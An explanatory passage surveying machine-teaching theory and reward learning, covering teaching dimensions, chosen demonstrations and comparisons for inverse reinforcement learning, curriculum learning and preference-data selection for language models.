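Researchers have studied at length whether the VC dimension, which governs learning from random examples, also limits how many examples a cooperative teacher needs. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) explains another limit that depends only on the number of rules. The recursive teaching dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. To find a rule that is easy to teach, the teacher picks an item on which the rules disagree, keeps the smaller group, and repeats. Each step removes at least half of the rules, so 2¹⁰⁰ rules shrink to one after at most 100 labels. The teacher can then remove that rule from the class and repeat the process.

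*Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) proves that a class with VC dimension d has a recursive dimension of at most about 39.4d² − 3.6d. For a VC dimension of 10, that is roughly 3,900 examples, so the simple halving argument gives a much tighter bound for a class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules. The true maximum is probably far lower than the quadratic bound. In the worst class found by then, the recursive dimension was only 5/3 of the VC dimension. The recursive dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension by any amount, and for large classes drawn at random it is almost always smaller.

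*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) studies preferences that depend on one another, as when someone prefers a formal tone when writing to a landlord but not to a flatmate. The recursive dimension of this class equals its VC dimension when there is no limit on how many features a preference may depend on.

Non-clashing teaching never needs more examples than recursive teaching, so the quadratic bound covers it too. Liu and Li present a flawed proof that, for finite classes, it also never needs more examples than the VC dimension. They claim that every class of VC dimension d contains a rule that is the only one to fit some set of d labels. They assign that set to the rule, remove the rule from the class and repeat. This is a recursive teaching plan, so the argument would also show that the recursive dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but Hu and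 colleagues report that Manfred Warmuth found a small class in which it does.

Warmuth's class is small enough to check by hand. It has ten rules over five messages, A to E, arranged in a circle. Five rules each accept only two neighbouring messages: AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. The other five each leave out two messages that aren't neighbours and accept the remaining three: ABD, BCE, CDA, DEB and EAC.

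- The VC dimension is 2. No rule accepts three messages in a row, and no rule rejects two neighbours together with the message opposite them, so every group of three messages is missing at least one combination of labels.
- Two labels never single out a rule. Whichever two messages the teacher picks and however she labels them, two or three rules fit. The first step of Liu and Li's procedure therefore finds nothing to remove.
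- The recursive dimension is 3, because three labels can single out every rule.

This refutes the proof but not necessarily the bound. Warmuth's class has a non-clashing scheme with two examples per rule. For AB, the teacher shows that A and B are fine. For ABD she shows A and D, and the other rules follow the same pattern round the circle. A counterexample to the bound would need a class where no such scheme works. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still described the general question as open in October 2026. They prove the bound for one family of classes, in which each rule accepts a point and its direct neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples per rule are always enough for these classes.

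Researchers have relaxed the rules for teaching so that the VC dimension bounds the number of examples needed. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues drop the Goldman-Mathias test, and their model never needs more examples than the VC dimension. In *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) let the teacher see the learner's current guess after each example. The number of examples then grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension.

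Sample compression is a related problem in which a sender keeps a few examples from a labelled dataset and a receiver has to reconstruct all the other labels from them. Until November 2026, the best general bound was exponential in the VC dimension, d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave a bound of order d² log² d, with a proof that an AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found on its own. The result doesn't settle the questions about teaching.

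### Whether people teach this way

A convention saves human effort only if the humans follow it. People do adapt their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who carried out a task with people who did so to teach it to someone. The two groups' behaviour differed as a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Even a standard algorithm that interpreted everyone's behaviour as if they were only doing the task learned more from the people who were teaching.

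But not all of them do it, and as Khan, Zhu and Mutlu's threshold study showed, they don't do it optimally. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the teacher watches a learner take a path through a network of points with rewards. The learner knows only some of the connections, and the teacher may reveal one more. To choose well, she has to infer from the path which connections the learner doesn't know.

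People's scores on this task fell into two clusters. The better teachers seemed to reason about what the learner was missing, while the others used rules of thumb, such as revealing a connection between high-reward points. Teaching by rules of thumb could be improved with help. When participants first had to mark three connections that the learner might not know, they taught better, and they continued to do so after the prompt was gone. Most of the language models tested already behaved like the ideal teacher, and the same prompt didn't reliably improve them. A model could therefore take over planning the examples, but in this task it could see all the rewards, whereas in value learning only the tenant knows them.

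What happens if the learner expects a teacher and the person isn't teaching? Suppose the chatbot assumes that the tenant has shown it the most gushing message she would accept, when she has only pasted in the last one she wrote. It will rule out everything warmer for no reason. Milli and Dragan, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), show that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let U(person, learner) be how well things turn out for the two of them, who share the same goal. A literal learner is the best match for a person who isn't teaching. A teaching person does whatever works best with a literal learner. A learner that expects teaching is the best match for that person. It follows that

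U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, expects teaching)

Each step holds because one side switches to its best response. The two mismatches are the second term, where the learner is literal, and the fourth, where it isn't, so a designer who can't tell whether people are teaching is safer with the literal learner. If people are teaching, that choice gives up the savings from mutual modelling, which are the gap between the first two terms.

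The teacher can be wrong about the learner as well. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, consider a household robot that several family members teach to set the table on different days. None of them sees what the others have taught, so they waste time teaching it things it already knows. In the simulations, four teachers take turns of two rounds each, and each teacher builds the comparisons herself. Mirenzi and Admoni count the rounds the robot's beliefs take to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward.

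| Who picks the comparisons | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 30 features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 48 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot has learned | 0.8 | 24 |
| Teachers who know only what they taught themselves | 1.1 | 33 |
| The same teachers, with corrections from the robot | 0.95 | 29 |

The corrections are comparisons that the robot shows at the start of each teacher's turn to demonstrate something it has already learned. The robot picks the one that removes the most error from its estimate of what that teacher believes. A plain summary of the robot's beliefs worked less well. It helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more it was no better than saying nothing.

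Even the perfectly informed teachers only halved the number of rounds, which is far from needing just two examples for any number of features. The robot in these simulations learns from each comparison without considering why the teacher chose it, so it belongs in the first row of the earlier table, where the number of examples grows with the number of features.

Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, alternating with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot got closer to the true reward when it gave the targeted corrections, but the effects were small, at 0.30 standard deviations compared with no corrections and 0.24 compared with plain summaries. In the rounds that participants taught, the targeted corrections had no significant advantage over the summaries. Participants could also see a picture of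 the correct arrangement throughout, and the tenant has no equivalent for a tactful letter. In some rounds the robot chose the comparisons, but the paper doesn't analyse those rounds, so the evidence for the twofold advantage of teaching over asking comes only from simulated teachers.

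## Teaching a reward function with chosen demonstrations and comparisons

On moving day, the tenant shows a robot how to carry boxes to the van, walking round the flowerbed although the shortest route crosses it. The robot has to work out how much she minds trampled flowers so that it can also choose good routes from starting points she didn't demonstrate. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward functions that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well.

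Most of this research assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here s is a state (such as the robot's position), φ(s) lists the state's features (such as whether there are flowers), and w holds the weight of each feature. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its total reward is w · μ, where μ is the discounted count of each feature in the states the policy leads to.

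### What one demonstrated step rules out

Suppose the tenant takes action a in state s, where she could have taken action b. If she always acts in the best way for her own weights, then

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) counts the features she meets if she takes a and then carries on as usual. The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and so form a half-space. A comparison between two routes gives a constraint of the same form. One demonstrated step therefore works like a comparison with every action that she could have taken but didn't.

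The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of all weights for which that policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that this class is the intersection of these half-spaces over all states and actions. Demonstrations of the policy can't narrow the weights down further than this class. The class always contains the zero reward, which makes all behaviour equally good, and whenever it contains w it also contains 2w. So the robot can't recover the tenant's exact weights, however long it watches her.

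Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set the teacher an easier task. The learner only has to find weights whose best policy earns as much under the teacher's reward function as the teacher's own policy does. Brown and Niekum show that any weights in the behavioural equivalence class meet this requirement, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state.

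Their example is a grid of six cells, which fits the tenant's garden if the one grey cell is the flowerbed:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Van | Flowerbed | Corner A |
| Path | Path | Corner B |

The robot moves one cell at a time, γ is 0.9, and the trip ends at the van, which counts as path. From corner A, the short route crosses the flowerbed and the detour goes down through B and along the bottom. The detour is at least as good if

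(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) × w(path) ≥ w(flowerbed)

The bracket comes to 2.539. If each path cell has a reward of −1, the flowerbed's reward must be −2.539 or lower to justify the detour. The tenant also heads for the van without wandering, so path cells can't have a positive reward. These two constraints together define the behavioural equivalence class, and one demonstration from A teaches everything that her behaviour in this garden can.

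The robot learns less from a demonstration that starts at B. The route along the bottom is no longer than the routes through the flowerbed, so her choice shows only that the flowerbed's penalty is at least as large as the path's. A robot that settled on a flowerbed penalty of 2 would drive perfectly from B but would drive through the flowerbed from A. The pair of weights can point in any direction in a plane. Of those 360 degrees, the demonstration from B leaves 45 possible, while the one from A leaves 21.5.

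### Covering every constraint

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first method for choosing demonstrations. At each step, the method picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume of weights still possible. It estimates that volume by drawing weights at random and counting how many satisfy all the constraints so far. On small maps with two routes or two goals, it chose starting points where the alternatives nearly balance, much like the two messages on either side of the tenant's cut-off. Learners given random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well on one map, and 8 times as many on the other.

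Brown and Niekum's method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't estimate volumes:

1. Compute the best policy for the teacher's true weights, and the feature counts for each action.
2. Write down all the half-spaces that define the behavioural equivalence class.
3. Remove every half-space that the others already imply.
4. Simulate demonstrations from each possible starting state and note which of the remaining half-spaces each one teaches.
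5. Pick the demonstration that teaches the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until it has covered them all.

In the garden, step 3 leaves two half-spaces. Step 5 picks the demonstration from A and stops.

Step 5 is the usual greedy approximation to set cover. Brown and Niekum state its guarantee as a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the classic result behind that figure, the greedy method has covered, after any number of picks, at least 63% of what the best set of that size could cover. Only a weaker, logarithmic bound holds for the number of demonstrations needed for full coverage. With 20 half-spaces, it allows up to 3.6 times the minimum. The guarantee also requires a learner that treats each demonstrated action as at least as good as every alternative. Three standard methods do this if they assume that the teacher never makes a mistake, including Bayesian inverse reinforcement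 learning, which gives each candidate reward a probability according to how well it explains the demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9×9 grids, where each cell had one of eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, which is one cell and the right move from it. Policy loss is how much less reward the learner's policy earns than the best policy, measured with the teacher's reward weights.

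| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong moves | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | none |

The volume method chose smaller sets because it stopped too early. Moves in a grid are often tied, since going right and then down is often as good as going down and then right. If the teacher demonstrates both moves from the same cell, the learner gets two opposite constraints, and only weights on the boundary between them satisfy both. That boundary has no volume, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty, although with eight features a seven-dimensional family of weights may still fit. Random sampling also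 tends to miss thin regions that do have volume, which is why ten million samples did better than 100,000 but still fell far short.

As the last row shows, about as many random pairs as SCOT used already gave the right move in 90% of cells, with a small policy loss. Careful choice removed most of the remaining mistakes, but the teacher still had to show the right move for about a fifth of the 81 cells. Cakmak and Lopes found much larger savings on maps where demonstrations from a few starting points determine the reward and those from most others teach almost nothing. The savings from careful teaching therefore depend on how rare the informative situations are.

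SCOT can also serve as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. In another test, on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features, the learner named a starting cell and received the best route from it. One strategy asked about the cell where the learner was least sure what to do, and did no better than random questions. Another asked about the cell where following the learner's best guess could lose the most reward, and came close to the sequence SCOT chose with full knowledge of the weights. On these grids, a teacher who knew the weights had little advantage over a learner that asked good questions.

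### A learner that expects good demonstrations

The robot could also take into account that the tenant chose where to start. Brown and Niekum's Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) does this by scoring each candidate reward R on two counts:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D, R)) × P(actions in D | R)

The second factor is the one an ordinary Bayesian learner uses, and it measures how well the demonstrated actions in D suit R. The learner computes the first factor by running SCOT to find the demonstrations a good teacher of R would have given, using the same number as in D. The gap is the difference between how tightly those demonstrations and the real ones constrain the optimal behaviour under R. The parameter λ sets how confident the learner is that someone chose the demonstrations well, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary Bayesian learner.

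Suppose the tenant demonstrates only from B. If she minded the flowers enough to make the detour from A, a good teacher would have started at A. BIO-IRL would therefore give more weight to rewards for which the robot should cut across from A. This is sensible if she was teaching, but if she just happened to be standing at B, the robot could drive over flowers she wanted it to avoid.

Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task in which the learner moves balls on a table into one of four corner bins, with 50 random sets of preferences. BIO-IRL learned more from the same demonstrations than the ordinary Bayesian method did. But SCOT had picked those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was exactly right. BIO-IRL also has to solve a teaching problem for every candidate reward it evaluates, which adds computing time but no human time.

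### Demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* extends SCOT to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, where the teacher halts the robot partway through a route. The paper first uses random feedback in a small grid with two features to measure how much each type narrows down the weights.

| Amount of feedback | Narrows the weights most | Second | Third | Least |
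|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five queries | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
| Unlimited | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Stops |

Demonstrations did better than comparisons at every budget from one query to 20, although comparisons had nearly caught up by 15. Demonstrations start well because one walk can give the robot many constraints. On her walk from A, the tenant passes through four cells and rejects three moves in each, which gives the robot twelve constraints, while a comparison gives it one. Comparisons do better in the long run because they can rank any two routes.

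The ranking of demonstrations and comparisons at small budgets depends on the feedback being random. Only two of the twelve constraints from the walk add information, and two well-chosen comparisons would supply both. One would compare the detour from A with the route across the flowerbed, and the other would compare a direct walk along the path with one that dawdles. The test also counts each demonstration and each comparison as one query. If carrying a box round the garden takes the tenant longer than choosing between two routes on a screen, comparisons could take less of the tenant's time in total, even if more are needed.

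A teacher can combine different types of feedback. In *Mavrl* (2026), a learner that inferred a single reward from several types together did better than learners that used only one.

### When more data from the same place doesn't help

The behavioural equivalence class describes what the robot needs to know in one environment. In the tenant's garden, the best route is the same whether the penalty for crossing the flowerbed is 3 or 10. In a garden where the detour is eight cells longer, that difference might change the best route. More demonstrations in the tenant's garden would never show which penalty is right, but comparisons could, if someone asked the tenant to choose between crossing the flowerbed and taking a needlessly long walk round the path.

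Even comparisons cannot resolve some ambiguities. If the first garden has no pond, nothing the tenant does or judges there reveals how she feels about driving through water. If every flowerbed cell is also muddy, no pair of routes separates her dislike of mud from her concern for the flowers. The paper proves a general version of this. If the routes in a second environment differ in some combination of features that never varies independently in the first, then some wrong reward agrees with all possible feedback from the first environment but misranks a pair of routes in the second. Adding a large amount to the true weights, in a direction that does not affect any comparison in the first environment, produces such a reward.

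The remedy is to teach in several environments. Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT) greedily picks environments until together they can reveal every constraint that matters, then greedily picks feedback within them. The researchers tested it in two simulated settings with 50 layouts each and held ten layouts out of the teaching. One setting was a plain 6×6 grid. In the other, the robot had to reach a goal without touching lava, and the true reward weights were −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step.

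The experiments measured regret, the reward the robot loses by following what it learned instead of the true weights. HSCOT brought regret to zero on the held-out plain grids with every type of feedback, and close to zero on the held-out lava layouts. A baseline that picked the same number of queries at random had higher regret in both settings. Across the 50 lava layouts, regret averaged 0.000 with demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, and 0.188 with emergency stops.

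HSCOT used only slightly fewer environments than the random baseline. With demonstrations, it used 4.3 instead of 5.2 on the plain grids, and 5.5 instead of 7.1 with lava. Most of the improvement must therefore come from which layouts and queries it picked. Even in the baseline, the type of query mattered. With lava, the robot learned more from random stops than from random comparisons, because the simulated teacher tends to stop it just before it hits lava, while two routes drawn at random seldom differ in whether they touch lava. Similarly, if the tenant compares random drafts of her letters, few pairs will differ in whether they give away her new address, even if that matters most to her.

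### Learners that see or move differently

SCOT and HSCOT assume that the teacher and learner use the same features. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) show that a learner with different features can copy a demonstration and still perform badly. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can detect only whether it is in the middle one. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step on average. The learner can't tell the two ends apart, so it may go to the left-hand end, alternate between the two cells there and earn −0.75 per step.

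The teacher can limit the damage by giving a worse demonstration, so a perfect one is not always best. If she alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns only 0.25 per step, but the learner loses only 0.25 per step if it copies her on the wrong side.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity called the teaching risk. Let A be the matrix that converts the true features into the ones the learner sees, and let w have length 1. Then

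ρ = the maximum of w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The teaching risk, ρ, is the length of the part of w that the learner can't see. If the tenant's weights are −0.8 for flowers and −0.6 for noise, and the robot has no microphone, the teaching risk is 0.6. When the learner perfectly copies everything it can see, its loss is at most ρ times the distance between its own feature counts and the teacher's. In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, the highest possible value, because the only feature the learner sees has zero weight. The bound is cautious, and many learners in Haug and colleagues' simulations did well despite a high teaching risk.

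More demonstrations cannot lower the teaching risk, so the teacher has to give the learner a new feature, for example by installing a microphone. Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever available feature reduces the risk most. It did much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner with each candidate feature. Someone first has to notice that the learner is missing something, though, and counting demonstrations leaves out that work.

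A learner may also have the right features but different abilities. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) describes two learners that share a reward, but an action that always works for the first often fails for the second. If it fails often enough, the first learner should take the action and the second should avoid it. Whichever choice the teacher demonstrates will mislead one of them, and leaving out the state where they face this choice teaches neither what to do there. The tenant's robot could be similarly misled if she steps over a low wall that it can't climb.

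Lopes and Melo also point out a circularity in the half-spaces. The term μ(s, a) counts the features that the tenant meets if she takes action a and then acts as usual. To compute it, the learner has to know how she usually acts, which is what she is trying to teach. A Bayesian learner can avoid this by working out the best continuation for each candidate reward, but that takes much more computation.

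### Mistakes in the demonstrations

A half-space permanently rules out the weights on its far side, so a single mistaken choice can exclude the true weights. Suppose the tenant's penalty is 1 for each path cell and 5 for the flowerbed, and she chooses between the two routes from A according to the Bradley-Terry model. The detour is better by 2.2, so she takes it 90% of the time. If she cuts across the flowerbed on the day she teaches the robot, a learner that treats each choice as a strict constraint concludes that the flowerbed's penalty is at most 2.539. If she then takes the detour on her next trip, only a penalty of exactly 2.539 fits both walks.

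When the flowerbed penalty is 2.6, the routes differ by only 0.055 and she picks the detour 51% of the time. Teaching algorithms often select close calls like this one because they narrow the range of possible weights the most. A learner that allows for errors can recover from a slip if it sees more demonstrations, but it can't always distinguish a slip from an unusual preference by behaviour alone.

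All the savings described so far come from settings without this problem. Brown and Niekum's guarantee assumes error-free demonstrations, and HSCOT models an expert who never errs. When Cakmak and Lopes recruited people online to teach, participants clicked on a starting square and the software drew the best route from it, so they couldn't demonstrate a bad route. Real teachers may need training first, which also takes human time. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) studies how machine teaching can guide novices towards expert-level demonstrations.

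### Why not hand over the weights?

SCOT starts by computing the best policy from w, so someone must already have specified w. In the test with eight features, w is a list of eight numbers, and SCOT used 17 demonstrations to convey it. If the learner uses the same features, giving it the list would be simpler. The test measures how few demonstrations a teacher needs to convey a reward she already knows in full, and conveying it may be a small part of the work of finding out what she wants.

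If the tenant can't put numbers on her preferences, a program could derive the half-spaces from her moves alone, without w. But she would have to supply the move for all 81 cells before SCOT could determine that 17 were enough.

Teachers that adapt to the learner also need to know the true reward, though they can manage without knowing how the learner learns. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019), the teacher watches the learner's current behaviour and picks the next demonstration to suit it. In a driving simulator, a teacher with only a rough estimate of the learner's behaviour did nearly as well as one that knew the learner's internal parameters. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023), the teacher sees only one route per round.

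Chosen demonstrations make more sense when the learner can't accept a list of weights. Haug and colleagues observe that a teacher who could add any feature would add the reward itself, which would bring the teaching risk to zero. They assume the teacher can't do this, because a robot can carry only certain sensors and a human student can take in only fairly simple features. Much of this research is aimed at teaching people, such as trainee surgeons and pilots. In those cases, a computer that knows the task can plan the demonstrations, which saves the student's time.

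In value learning, where the person is the teacher, the most useful product may be plain advice. Cakmak and Lopes explained to some of their online participants what makes a demonstration informative, and those participants chose better starting points than the ones who taught without the explanation. A good starting point is one from which reasonable people might choose different routes, rather than one from which almost any preference would lead to the same route. The tenant can follow this advice without quantifying anything. She only has to notice that the shortest way from corner A goes through the flowers, and start from that corner.

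## Whether the order of examples reduces the feedback needed

The order in which the tenant shows her examples makes no difference to many of the learners described so far. A learner that eliminates rules is left with the same rules whatever the order, and a Bayesian learner arrives at the same probabilities. But a neural network adjusts its weights a little after each batch, so what it learns from one batch depends on the weights it had after the earlier ones.

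Researchers call a deliberate order a curriculum. It consists of a difficulty score, which ranks the examples, and a pacing rule, which sets how soon the harder ones join in. One common pacing rule comes from machine translation. At step t out of T, the learner draws its examples at random from the easiest fraction c(t) of the dataset, where

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²)

If the starting fraction c₀ is 10%, the learner is using the easiest 51% of the examples a quarter of the way through training, and the easiest 71% halfway through. Harder examples are therefore added more and more slowly, which gives the network time to learn them.

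A curriculum can save computer time if the network reaches the same accuracy after fewer passes over the same labelled examples. It saves the tenant time only if the network needs fewer labelled examples to reach that accuracy. Many papers measure neither saving. They report better results from the same labels and the same amount of training, which suggests that fewer labels might have been enough but doesn't show how many.

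### Easy shapes first

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) brought the idea into modern machine learning. Under its definition of a curriculum, an example's weight can only rise during training, and the mix of examples must become more varied until the learner trains on the full dataset.

One experiment tested whether starting with easy examples helps a small network learn to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy set had 10,000 squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the full set had 10,000 shapes of all proportions. Networks could make up to 256 passes through the data. Those that spent the first 128 passes on the easy set made fewer errors than those that trained on the full set throughout.

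Those networks had also seen twice as many images, so Bengio and colleagues trained others on both sets mixed together. The others still did worse, so the networks learned more from the same 20,000 labels in one order than in the other. But a computer had drawn and labelled every image, and the experiment didn't measure how many labels the better order could have saved.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used 50 training points, some of which fell on the wrong side of the true boundary by chance. Training only on the points that fell on the correct side reduced the error rate from 17.1% to 16.3%. "Easy" here means free of noise, and a teacher can pick out these points only if she already knows the boundary.

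In 2021, three researchers ran a much larger test, comparing easy-first, hard-first and random order across thousands of orderings on standard image benchmarks. In all three, the network started with a small pool of examples that grew during training, so the comparison separated the effect of the order from the effect of the growing pool. With a normal training budget, random order did at least as well as the other two, and any small benefit came from the growing pool. Easy-first order helped when the researchers cut the training time or when the data were noisy, but hard-first order didn't help in either case.

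When training time is short, ordering the examples saves training steps, not labels. The gain with noisy data is more relevant to value learning, since labelers disagree with one another about a quarter of the time. But every image in these benchmarks already had a label, so this gain also came from using existing labels better rather than from collecting fewer.

### What easy examples can reveal

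Order provably matters in one well-understood problem, which is learning a kind of rule called a parity. For example, suppose five switches on a panel of 100 control a lamp, which is on whenever an even number of those five are down. The learner has to work out from examples which five they are, out of about 75 million possible sets.

If every switch in every example is set up or down at random, no single switch gives any clue, because the lamp is on half the time either way. Even four of the five relevant switches together give no clue. A network trained by gradient descent improves its guess in small steps, but a guess with four correct switches predicts the lamp no better than one with none. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) notes that the learner may have to search through all the possible sets of switches.

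Now suppose just one switch is down. If the lamp is off, that switch is one of the five relevant ones; otherwise it is irrelevant. Examples with few switches down therefore reveal the relevant switches almost one at a time, much as changing one feature of the toy house did.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove how much this can speed up training. Their dataset mixes a few of these sparse examples into a large number of random ones. With d switches, a network that trains on the sparse examples first and then on everything needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d. The same network needs at least about d² steps if it sees the examples in random order. For 100 switches, that is a hundredfold difference, leaving constants aside. (The lower bound requires at least six relevant switches and some noise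 in the training steps.)

This proof shows a gap in the number of training steps, and nobody has proved a similar gap in the number of labels. Its conditions would also require an impractical amount of labelling. It assumes that fewer than one example in d⁴ is sparse, where d is the number of switches. For 100 switches, that is fewer than one in 100 million, so the dataset needs at least around ten billion labelled examples to contain enough sparse ones.

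In experiments with 100 switches, Abbe and colleagues found that putting sparse examples first could reduce the number of labelled examples needed. When sparse examples were very rare, training in random order took about a million labelled examples to find five relevant switches. The advantage of putting sparse examples first was largest when they made up 1% of the data. In a test that varied the number of relevant switches, 100,000 labelled examples with the sparse ones first were enough every time. When half of the examples were sparse, putting them first slowed training.

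The curriculum substantially reduces the number of labels needed, but gradient descent without it uses far more than the task requires. Identifying one set out of 75 million takes at least 27 yes-or-no answers, and a person free to choose the examples could do it in 100 by flipping each switch in turn. Even with the curriculum, gradient descent needs a thousand times as many labels as a learner that is given good examples and knows what kind of rule to look for.

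Computing the difficulty score in this problem requires no feedback, because anyone can count the switches that are down without knowing what the lamp does. Difficulty is rarely this easy to score in more realistic tasks.

Easy examples can also be misleading. Cornacchia and Mossel study functions that work like a lamp controlled by one set of switches when few switches are up and by a different set otherwise. A network that starts with examples where few switches are up learns the wrong set for the rest. They prove that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a function of this type that the network can't learn in a reasonable time. A user's preferences could have the same structure. If she likes her two-line texts blunt and her formal letters gentle, starting a chatbot on the texts doesn't help it write the letters.

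### Ordering demonstrations

When the examples are demonstrations, the best one to show next may be hard for the learner. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, define the difficulty of a demonstration for an agent as

difficulty = 1 / (the probability that the agent would choose all of the demonstrated actions)

The teacher calculates each demonstration's difficulty for the learner and for herself, then shows the one with the highest ratio of learner difficulty to teacher difficulty. Suppose the tenant would take the detour from corner A 90% of the time, while the robot, which hasn't learned about the flowers, would take it 10% of the time. The detour's difficulty is 10 for the robot and 1.1 for the tenant, a ratio of 9. If both would take the bottom route from B 90% of the time, the ratio there is 1, so she should demonstrate the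 detour from A. Dividing by her own difficulty steers her away from showing behaviour that isn't typical of her.

Yengera and colleagues prove that, for a learner that infers a linear reward function from demonstrations, the number of demonstrations needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining error. Each further digit of accuracy therefore requires about the same number of additional demonstrations. An earlier method had a similar guarantee, but its teacher had to know exactly how the learner updates its weights.

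The experiment used a driving simulator with eight kinds of road and obstacles such as stones, cars and pedestrians. The method taught the learner faster than random order or SCOT did. SCOT fixes its set of demonstrations in advance, while this method could return to a kind of road on which the learner had got worse. The experiment measured progress per round of demonstrations, so a person who gave the demonstrations herself would save time. But the saving comes at least partly from choosing which demonstrations to give, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

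The teacher in the simulator was a program that had computed the best policy from the true reward. It also checked the learner's policy, and checking every 40 rounds worked nearly as well as checking every round. In a separate test on navigation puzzles, the researchers replaced a demonstration's difficulty for the teacher with a task-specific score, and ranking by difficulty for the learner alone did about as well as using both. Ranking by the learner's difficulty alone reduces training but not the number of demonstrations people must provide, because a demonstration's difficulty for the learner can only be measured once the demonstration exists.

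### Easy and hard comparisons

Recent work on curricula for language models mostly uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It puts the following quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula as the reward of a reply:

β × log(probability of the reply now / its probability under a reference model)

The reference model is usually the language model before this training, and β sets how strongly the method penalizes differences from it.

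Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how hard each labelled pair was by training models on half of the pairs and checking how badly they predicted the other half. They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets of about 61,000 and 7,000 pairs. Leaving out the hardest pairs helped a great deal. With only the easier half of the larger dataset, Mistral-7B's replies beat GPT-4 Turbo's 28.9% of the time on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO on all the pairs. The order of the easy pairs hardly mattered, since shuffling them worked about as well as sorting them.

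The hard pairs don't seem to be simply mislabelled, because the results didn't recover when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. They think these pairs are beyond what the model can learn. As support, they report that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

The benefit of dropping hard pairs doesn't seem reliable, though. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a version of Llama-3-8B already trained to follow instructions. The resulting model won 1.1% of its comparisons, while the one trained with ordinary DPO won 20.3%.

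Pang and colleagues keep the hard pairs. They sort the pairs by the gap between the two replies' ratings, train with DPO from the largest gap down, and switch to plain imitation of the preferred reply for the 7,387 closest pairs. With the base version of Llama-3-8B, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 16.8% to 36.7% but lowered the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method is also sensitive to where the switch happens. When they used imitation for about half of the pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 2.6%.

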